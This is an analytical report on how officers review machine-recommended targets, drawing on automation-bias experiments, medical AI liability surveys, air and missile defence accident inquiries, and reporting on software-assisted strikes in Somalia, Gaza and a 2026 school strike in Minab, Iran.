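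Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An officer may therefore sincerely but wrongly tell an inquiry that the folder included a recent check of who used the building.

### Deference to experience and to rank

People are less likely to doubt a colleague with a good record. Cymek cites a laboratory study in which people checked a document that someone else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable. Reputation alone seems to matter less. In a simulated test of copper components, some second inspectors were told that they were following a highly experienced colleague, though they could see that this colleague had found only 66 percent of the flaws. They found as many of the remaining flaws as inspectors who were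 told nothing about their partner's experience.

People can revise their trust in a colleague when they see the colleague's mistakes, but a general seldom sees a captain's. Of the 60 sites the captain identified as munitions stores, 57 were, and the general may never hear about the other three. The captain has earned some deference, which is reasonable for most folders. But the general defers just as much on the folder with the clinic, because nothing distinguishes it from the rest.

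The general outranks the captain and has no reason to fear contradicting one. Deference to rank, unlike deference to expertise, is therefore more likely to affect the general's subordinates, before the folder arrives. If the general has said at the morning briefing that the supply stores must be gone by Thursday, the captain and the major examine the night video knowing which answer the general wants. The general then receives two signatures that partly reflect the general's own wishes and mistakes them for independent support.

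There is little direct evidence on rank. Cymek cites interviews with hospital staff who double-check medicine doses, which found reduced effort, skipped checks under time pressure and a tendency to defer to authority. Interviews can show that staff recognise these problems, but they can't measure how often errors get through as a result. Aviation trains crews to address the wider problem of poor teamwork. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe how this training, called crew resource management, grew out of a series of airline accidents in which the crew was at fault. It teaches pilots, among other things, to draw on their teammates' opinions, and medicine later adopted it.

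### What people blame a reviewer for

If the general has doubts and refuses the strike, that decision goes against the machine's output and the judgment of two officers, all of which will have been correct if the building really was an arms store. Studies of medical malpractice offer the best evidence on how others might judge the general in that case.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. A hospital AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less blame. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice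 Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study and added German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts appoint physicians like these as experts in malpractice cases.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
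| Accepted advice to give an unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give an unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. That doctor had departed from ordinary practice as well as from the computer's advice, so the low rating isn't purely a penalty for ignoring AI. The bottom two rows better separate the effect of ignoring AI from that of departing from ordinary practice. A doctor who rejected strange advice and did what most doctors do got no credit for it. Americans in 2020 rated rejecting the strange advice slightly below accepting it, and in the later samples the difference was too small to matter.

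The penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank among Americans, from 1.9 points to 0.7. The two surveys worded the question somewhat differently, which may explain some of the drop, but it is still a reason not to rely heavily on the larger figure.

The same problem is sharper in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 people found radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Nearly 75 percent of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist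 had read the scan once, already knowing the AI's result, compared with 53 percent if the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing that result. The radiologist's conclusion and the patient's injury were the same in both versions.

This gives officers a second reason to write down their judgement before seeing the machine's label, because the record may protect them if they later disagree with the label and turn out to be wrong. Penn State mentions another protection from the same team's earlier work, in which jurors blamed radiologists less when they knew the AI's error rates.

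These findings carry over to officers only in part. The German physicians are the closest match, since officers usually answer to other officers. The physicians were more lenient than the lay groups but still preferred the doctor who followed standard advice. However, targeting has no equivalent of medicine's standard dose. The medical cases also differ in that either mistake hurts the same patient. A general who wrongly approves a strike kills people on the other side of the front, while one who wrongly refuses may lose soldiers whose commanders and families are much nearer.

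A small calculation shows how strongly uneven blame could affect a decision. Let p be the general's estimate of the probability that a target is wrong. Let a be the blame the general expects for approving a wrong target, and r the blame for refusing a sound one. A general who cared only about avoiding blame would refuse when

p × a > (1 − p) × r, which is the same as p > r / (a + r).

If a wrongful strike and a mistaken refusal bring equal blame, this general refuses any target that is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken refusal brings three times as much blame, the general approves until the chance of error passes 75 percent. The threshold also depends on how often each mistake is discovered. If the blame is equal but every mistaken refusal is discovered and only one wrongful strike in ten is, the threshold rises from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

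Fear of blame can also lead a reviewer to refuse sound targets. After a scandal over a bombed clinic, a general might expect nine times as much blame for approving a wrong target as for refusing a sound one, and would then refuse whenever the chance of error exceeded 10 percent. Most of the refused targets could be real arms stores. Such caution may explain some of Israeli personnel's reluctance to approve machine-proposed strikes with high expected civilian harm, though the experiment did not test for it.

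When in doubt, the general is legally required to get more information, but none of these thresholds includes that requirement. Another drone pass takes time, and Talbert argues that armed forces tend to measure momentum rather than deliberation. If evaluations reward the number of targets processed and punish hesitation, they immediately count the request against the general as a delay, without recording the clinic it might have saved. Talbert argues from professional experience and gives no data on promotions. The argument seems plausible, and an army could test it by comparing the evaluations of officers who often send folders back with those of officers who rarely do.

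### Options that never reach the general

A general can overrule a recommendation only after seeing a reason to doubt it or a better option. Talbert uses the term "triage trap" for cases where software determines which options a commander sees. In ordinary automation bias, the commander looks at several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system has already filtered out the others, and the commander can only approve or reject the one left.

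In the cold store case, the missing options might include stopping the trucks on the road, hitting a fuel depot that the software ranked 40th, or waiting for daylight. A competing explanation could also be missing, such as that the trucks deliver food at night because the road is too dangerous by day. Talbert goes a little far in saying that choice has disappeared, because the general still has a veto. But it is hard to use a veto well without knowing the alternatives.

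Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system was watching hotel cameras for a role-player, who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system did not malfunction, but it had not learned to recognise this, so it gave that camera a low priority and ranked more confident matches from other cameras above it. An analyst found the role-player only after another sensor suggested that the person had left the building. The analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised an uneven walk.

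The case supports the argument but suggests a limit. The analyst recovered the lost option because the raw footage still existed and a different sensor contradicted the ranking. If the same software had processed both sources, the contradiction might never have appeared.

Human staffs have always filtered options too, but a commander could ask a colonel what the staff had dropped and why. With a ranked list drawn from millions of detections, there may be nobody who knows. The cockpit experiments suggest the problem is hard to fix, because filtered options lead to errors of omission, and neither a second crew member nor the lesson about automation bias reduced those errors.

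### Putting an officer above a subordinate and a machine

None of these experiments placed an officer above a subordinate who had already accepted a machine's recommendation, but researchers could run one with familiar methods. Majors with targeting experience would review folders on targets whose true identity the researchers knew, including some the machine had labelled wrongly. One group would see only the machine's label, a second would also see a captain's "confirmed", and a third would see a colonel's instead. Comparing the second and third groups would measure the effect of rank. Half of each group would have two minutes per folder and half would have twenty. The researchers would count how many wrong targets the majors stopped, how many valid ones they refused and how often they asked for information that was not in the folder.

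The experiment would need about 110 majors if each reviewed ten wrong targets. That is fewer than half the number of cadets in the West Point experiment. The estimate supposes that majors catch 60 percent of wrong targets when only the machine has endorsed them and 40 percent when a captain has too. For a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 95 decisions on wrong targets in each of the six groups if all the decisions were independent. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, and allowing for moderate similarity nearly doubles that number.

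Deciding how many of the folders should be wrong is harder. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, as Cymek notes of baggage screening and mammography. If half of the folders were wrong, the majors would stay suspicious, and the results would overstate how well real reviewers, who mostly see sound folders, catch errors. If 5 percent were wrong, each major would have to review 200 folders to come across ten errors. At two minutes a folder, this would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, about the length of a real shift. At twenty minutes, it would take nearly 67 hours, so the researchers would probably have to build the slower half of the experiment into a long military exercise.

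## Accident inquiries in air and missile defence

Air defence crews perform a task similar to the laboratory volunteers', but under fire. They read a screen, hear their colleagues' interpretations and decide within minutes or seconds whether to shoot. When crews have shot down the wrong aircraft, official investigators have sometimes compared the recorded radar data with what the crew believed. Their reports also show what a superior heard before the shot and whether that superior could check it.

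### An airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all of the about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which links a powerful radar to computers and consoles, had recorded data during the incident. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared this data with the crew's testimony.

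The flight lasted seven minutes, and the Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats throughout. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment around the control room. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civil airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there.

Aegis recorded an aircraft that climbed steadily and transmitted a single identification code, in the mode that civil aircraft use. The crew came to believe that it was an F-14 diving at them. The fighter label originated with a separate code reader. An operator had selected the aircraft on it, but the reader kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left. It picked up one brief military code, probably from a plane on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14.

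The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. A petty officer kept calling out falling altitudes, eventually shouting them, although his own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. An account reproduced in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* attributes the mistake to the track numbers instead. In this account, the airliner's number had changed from 4474 to 4131, the computer gave 4474 to an American jet descending far away, and the captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474 and got a correct answer about the jet instead of the airliner. The official timeline partly supports this, since an operator did briefly call up track 4474, which was then 110 miles away at 448 knots, close to the speed that crew members later remembered.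 But the published timeline contains no such question from the captain, and Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships.

Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the investigation. It supplied altitude, speed and code, from which a careful reader might have inferred an airliner. Kahn and colleagues are therefore not quite right to cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The officer advising Rogers on air threats simply did not look at the data. He testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. So the crew trusted one instrument too much and paid too little attention to another. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied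 on the Aegis data alone.

### What the admiral approved

Rear Admiral Anthony Less commanded the task force from a ship at a pier in Bahrain. About three minutes before the launch, officers on the Vincennes told his headquarters that an Iranian F-14 was closing on them and had ignored a warning. They intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away, and asked whether Less agreed. He did, but told them to warn the aircraft before firing.

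According to the US Department of Defense, Less had no usable live data link and could not have verified any of this independently. He relied on his confidence in Rogers and Aegis. In the published record, nobody told him that the F-14 label was based on one brief signal. He gave his approval before the false reports of a descent began, so he never reviewed them. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last of those reports may have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive.

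The condition that Less attached added little protection, because the ship was already sending warnings and either a hostile pilot or a busy one might fail to answer. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot, who was climbing and talking to controllers, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Some of the warnings were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard them was unlikely to think they were meant for him. Rogers nevertheless counted the lack of a reply as one of his reasons to fire.

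The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, offered a better check. It had its own radar and code reader, and members of its crew saw a climbing aircraft with a civil code. Two of them recalled judging it to be a flight of pilgrims to Mecca, but the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing this. The captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of how far from his own ship it would pass, and turned his attention to another plane. The Sides had just come under Rogers's tactical command, but the published timeline contains no discussion between the two captains of what the aircraft was. About a minute before the missiles were launched, the crew of the Sides sent one last warning, which included the airliner's code so that the pilot could tell it was meant for him.

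For the Gulf, Rogers had also moved his best air defence officer to a seat beside him, leaving an inexperienced officer at the desk that normally coordinated the air picture. The chain aboard the ship still had the same number of people, but Crist concluded that the move had in effect removed a double check.

Fogarty recommended no discipline, but Crist sent the air defence adviser a letter of censure for passing on reports without confirming them, when a glance at the console would have shown the altitude rising. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the Secretary of Defense did so. Crowe argued that officers in battle must rely on their subordinates and can't double-check every piece of data, and he held Iran principally responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gun battle. His point about reliance is reasonable for each officer individually. But the petty officer, the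 adviser, the captain and the admiral all had a part in the decision, and none of them faced formal consequences.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Fifteen years later, American crews made the opposite mistake with the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot needs an operator's consent to fire, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes it. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an engineer told him the designers had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft.

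On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when they could have been limited to the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery's crew believed the missile symbol on their screen, which appeared to be heading straight at them.

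No superior approved the shot that downed the Tornado, because the rules allowed a battery to fire in self-defence. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The battery could hardly have consulted anyone, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

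The board also found that a short delay would probably have been enough to save the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The board put the time available at about one minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The crew could perhaps have made a voice call in a minute, but if they had less than ten seconds, a superior could have helped only beforehand, for example by having the criteria narrowed or by routing returning aircraft away from the batteries.

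### A second look that did not work

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the software reported as an incoming ballistic missile. At the battalion command post, the tactical director ordered the launchers brought to ready. According to Hawley, the director intended only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

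Without the standby rule, the system would presumably have fired at the false track sooner, so the rule did not cause the accident, though it failed to prevent it. This time a superior was in the chain of command and had real power over the shot. The director had no second source of information about the supposed missile and had either forgotten or never known what the order would do. An army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

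The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve each shot. Hawley notes that missile attacks often leave too little time for such a request, so the new rule largely removed the Patriot from the war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Review by a higher headquarters had ended the friendly-fire shootings, but it might also have kept the batteries from stopping a real attack.

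### Trust in a system that is nearly always right

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence in the same campaign a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, so the software may have had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

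Suppose the software had two million chances to misclassify an aircraft and did so once in a million. It would produce two false targets alongside the nine real missiles, so 2 out of 11 alarms, or 18 percent, would be false. That happens to be the share of friendly aircraft among the American Patriot engagements. A crew could have been told truthfully that the software almost never misclassifies an aircraft, and still have faced nearly a one-in-five chance of killing its own side each time the alarm sounded.

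Nobody had trained the crews to think this way. Hawley quotes a description of the Patriot units' culture: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Operational tests had revealed misclassifications years earlier, but the information did not reach operator training. The army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers' skill at keeping track of all the aircraft around them had atrophied because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the war, a senior member of the army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

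Ding (2024) argues that improving the army's culture and structure could not have prevented the Patriot's computer malfunction, which came from a disconnect between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it. He also traces the Vincennes disaster to software choices. He has a point, since the big screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, and the Patriot's criteria were too broad before any crew used the system. But his account is compatible with one that stresses culture and structure, because a crew that knew about the faults could have treated an alarm with more suspicion. The people who knew most about the weakness worked in testing and development, so a call to the next officer up would probably not have reached them.

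The army later tested an extra layer of command. A new cell at battalion level, modelled loosely on the control room of an Aegis cruiser, would make the decision to fire instead of the two people in a battery's van. In the 2006 trials that Hawley observed, shootings of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". This suggests that adding a layer of people with the same training, looking at the same doubtful tracks, may not help much. But the trials don't show that the cell was a bad idea, because Hawley blames much of the result on poor preparation of the test crews.

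### A call that got no answer

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. The aircraft had been flying normally. Iran's civil aviation body blamed a misaligned radar and an operator's error, according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). By the Iranian account, the misalignment led the operator to mistake an airliner leaving Tehran for a hostile object.

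The operator then tried to consult a superior, but summaries of the Iranian findings differ on what happened. According to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), the operator notified command but never received a reply. According to OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors*, the unit could not get through to the coordination centre. Headquarters had a chance to act only if the message arrived, and in that case somebody there failed to do so. Both summaries report that the operator fired without approval, in breach of Iranian procedure.

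A superior could have made a great difference here, because headquarters could in principle have learned from air traffic control that the object was the flight to Kyiv. The operator could not see this from a misaligned radar. The rule required consent, so the operator should have held fire when no answer came. Instead, the operator treated the silence as permission, and nothing in the equipment prevented this. The consent rule failed when the radio link was lost, and any rule that depends on such a link needs to hold without it.

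The Iranian account deserves some caution because it blames the decisive mistakes on a small unit. Ukraine's foreign minister called the final report "a cynical attempt to hide the true reasons" for the shootdown, in a statement carried by Sawt Beirut. Iran said that it had put several people on trial. The investigators also faulted the wider risk management, concluding that it was ineffective and had "failed to protect the flight safety" of the airliner (Werfelman (2021), in *Mistaken Identity*). Whoever could have closed the airspace that night had hours to decide, far longer than the seconds available to the operator.

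### False alarms of nuclear attack

Officers who watched for nuclear attack had only minutes to judge a warning, with far more at stake, and their checks caught the false alarms. On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario got into the live computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip twice put false counts of incoming missiles on American screens.

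The Americans had a fixed sequence of conference calls for evaluating missile warnings. Duty officers first assessed the warning in a missile display conference. If they could not dismiss it, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. The 1979 and 1980 alarms never reached that last step, because officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no attack. The senior people on the call could therefore add information missing from the screens, since the sensors were sound and the fault lay in the computers that combined and passed on their data.

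Commanders could also prepare their forces while they waited. In 1979 fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines. These steps could all be reversed. The Patriot director took a similar precaution by ordering the launchers to ready, but that order led to a missile launch.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. *Army of None* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier, and that the country was on alert for retaliation. More launch reports followed, and the computer rated its data as highly reliable. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm to be false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. He later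 explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with so few missiles, and that he did not trust the new system.

The Patriot calculation applies even more strongly here. If a system gives one false alarm per decade, and the chance of a surprise nuclear attack in a decade is 1 percent, about 99 alarms out of 100 will be false, whatever confidence level the computer reports. Tension in 1983 may have made an attack more likely than that, but Petrov still had good reason to doubt the alarm, though he was also lucky.

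In this case a subordinate, rather than a reviewing superior, stopped the false warning. Petrov kept it from reaching people who would have had even less time to question it. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, which does not name him, notes that he could lawfully have sent the warning on. It recommends that armed forces encourage such interventions, but also hold people responsible when they override a machine without justification and make matters worse. That seems fair in principle, but it could add to the uneven blame that may already discourage overrides.

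### Who had something to add

| Case | What the machine showed | What the operator concluded | What a superior heard | What the superior could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civil code; one stray military code | A diving F-14 | "F-14, closing, ignoring warnings" (in substance) | Nothing in the time available |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The same | Nothing before the shot | Not consulted |
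| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | The same | The same false track | No second source in use |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An object on a false bearing | A hostile target | Disputed, possibly nothing | Probably civil flight information |
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | A missile attack | A possible attack | The warning | Satellite and radar stations |
| Petrov, 1983 | A few missiles | A false alarm | No report of an attack | Petrov decided first |

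Neither too much trust in machines nor too little explains all these accidents. The Patriot crews in Kuwait believed a wrong classification, while the men around Rogers on the Vincennes neglected correct data. A superior who urged more scepticism of computers would have helped in Kuwait but might have done harm on the Vincennes.

Consulting a more senior officer helped when that officer could reach a different source of information, as NORAD's commanders could. Less had no such source, so his consent added no evidence, as happens in the error model when all the reviewers consult the same outdated database. The useful information was often elsewhere: on a frigate under Rogers's command, in the Patriot's test reports, and in the Tornado's next few seconds of flight. The Tornado case is an argument for a minimum decision time where the threat allows one.

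A reviewing officer's distance from the fighting might still have some value. Admiral Less was not in a tilting room with guns firing overhead, and a calm officer can ask a simple question, such as how the crew knew that the aircraft was an F-14. An accurate answer would have been that they had seen one signal, once. But the crew of the Vincennes may not have been able to give that answer in the seconds available.

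### Reviews that leave no report

Investigators open an inquiry after an accident, but nobody writes a report when an admiral's question keeps a ship from firing on an airliner. Accident inquiries therefore cannot show how often review by a superior works, since ten failures might come from a practice that fails half the time or from one that fails once in a thousand times.

Fogarty's investigators recorded that American ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft and other contacts in the month before the shootdown. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The figures don't show how often a superior talked a captain out of firing. Warnings can also cause harm. On 8 June, a British Airways flight followed an American warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls involving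 the Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, from which the army might have learned a good deal if someone had counted them.

Most of the reports come from the armed forces or governments that fired, and the published Vincennes report has many passages blacked out. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the right clue look more obvious than it was. They can establish fairly well what a console displayed, but their claims about what an officer would have done with one more fact are less certain, as Crist and Crowe's disagreement about the altitude shows.

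Each inquiry also tends to correct the last mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark did not fire back. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules emphasising that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty lists the Stark among the things on Rogers's mind fourteen months later, when the aircraft on his screen did not answer.

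## Targeting at high volume in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

For campaigns in which software helped choose the targets, no government has published anything as detailed as Fogarty's report. The evidence comes from journalists, groups that count the dead, and officials, most of them anonymous. It is less complete than a cruiser's recorded radar data, but unlike the air defence inquiries, it covers cases in which a staff prepares hundreds of strikes and may have weeks or years to check them.

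### Somalia after 2017

The US military brought Maven's image-recognition software to an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose after the software arrived, and found no evidence that the software reduced it.

The rules for approving strikes had also changed that year. In March 2017 President Trump exempted parts of Somalia from rules that required review in Washington and near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians. Commanders could now approve strikes themselves and accept more risk to civilians. The military declared about 35 strikes in Somalia in 2017 and about 63 in 2019. More strikes under a looser standard would probably have harmed more civilians even if analysts had kept watching drone video by eye. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of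 a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, which also suggests that the rules mattered.

A researcher could try to separate the two causes by comparing the harm per strike in the nine months between the new rules and the new software with the harm per strike afterwards. But that comparison would rely on a few dozen strikes at most, and on casualty figures that the military and outside groups dispute. The causes may also have worked together, since looser rules permit more strikes and faster software finds more possible targets. Shabibi's finding counts against the claim that image recognition makes strikes safer by itself, but it is weaker evidence that the software made them more dangerous.

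Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to judge who was in it in the middle of a raid.

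### Gaza: twenty seconds and a threshold

The best-known claim about rushed review comes from the Israeli magazine +972, which in April 2024 published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. The army had checked a sample of the system's identifications and found that about one in ten was wrong.

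The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or to predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about words, because a database that ranks people can serve much the same purpose as a system that identifies them. The military also described what analysts were supposed to do, while the officers described what they did, so outsiders can't tell from these accounts how common the 20-second check was.

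Even if 20-second reviews were common, their length may matter less than people assume. Checking that the target is male would reveal the error if a woman had borrowed a militant's phone, but not if a male teacher had the same name as a militant. Spending 40 seconds on the same check would not reveal the second error either.

Later reporting focused more on the level of confidence commanders would accept. One of the officers who spoke to +972 had already said that on days with too few targets, they attacked people with lower scores. Suppose, for illustration, that the system is wrong about 5 percent of the 1,000 people with the highest scores and 20 percent of the next 1,000. Lowering the threshold to include both groups would raise the number of wrong targets from 50 to 250. To get back to 50, reviewers would have to catch four out of five errors, which would be difficult with only 20 seconds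 per target.

A commander sets such a threshold once, in advance, for everyone. The New York Times reported in December 2024, in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters*, that the Israeli command made a related decision at the start of the war, when it let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. If these accounts are right, the most important review by superiors in the Gaza war took place before any analyst looked at a target. An inquiry that looked only at the 20 seconds would make the analyst a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the people who set the threshold and the civilian limit.

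### A school on a target list

The invented cold store, with its clinic on the ground floor, closely resembles a real case in Minab, a town in southern Iran. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported a toll of 168 for weeks, and a local prosecutor lowered it to 156 in April.

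The school was emptying when the missiles hit. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes how staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. A surviving teacher said the second missile followed the first in less than a minute. Preliminary findings identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which has no crew. An aircrew might have noticed a crowd of parents at a supposed military building, so the strike lacked that final check unless someone else was watching.

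Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released. Several newsrooms agree on the main points, but they may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not independently confirm one another.

### The note that stayed in another system

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Workers also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field, and painted the walls blue and pink.

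The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the American armed forces develop targets, still coded the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the strike coordinates, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings. It is less clear how the building was listed in the record. In an early Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one source said officials had identified it as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area. Later accounts describe a naval facility.

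At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 with a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An anonymous US official similarly told the Associated Press that the finding never spread widely enough among the staffs and agencies involved. The people developing targets did not know that the building was a school.

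The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Los Angeles Times also reported that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. If so, the stranded note is only part of the explanation, because each review was another chance to notice what the analyst had seen.

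The age of the imagery is also only a partial explanation. Staff used images that were seven years old, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Decoder, so they would have dated from about 2019. Yet an image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter that draws mainly on a Bloomberg investigation from September. A reviewer who looked closely at a 2019 image and asked what the building was for could probably have recognised a school, but one who checked only that the building was where the file placed it would have found nothing wrong.

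### Checks before the strike

The compound was a deliberate target, so time pressure at the moment of launch can't be the main excuse. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual process from interviews with former military leaders. Central Command keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers recheck each target. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare new satellite images with old ones, pixel by pixel.

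Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab. The comparison is the step most likely to reveal that a building has changed, but staff request it only when they already suspect something. A reviewer with an outdated file and one current picture may have little reason to be suspicious.

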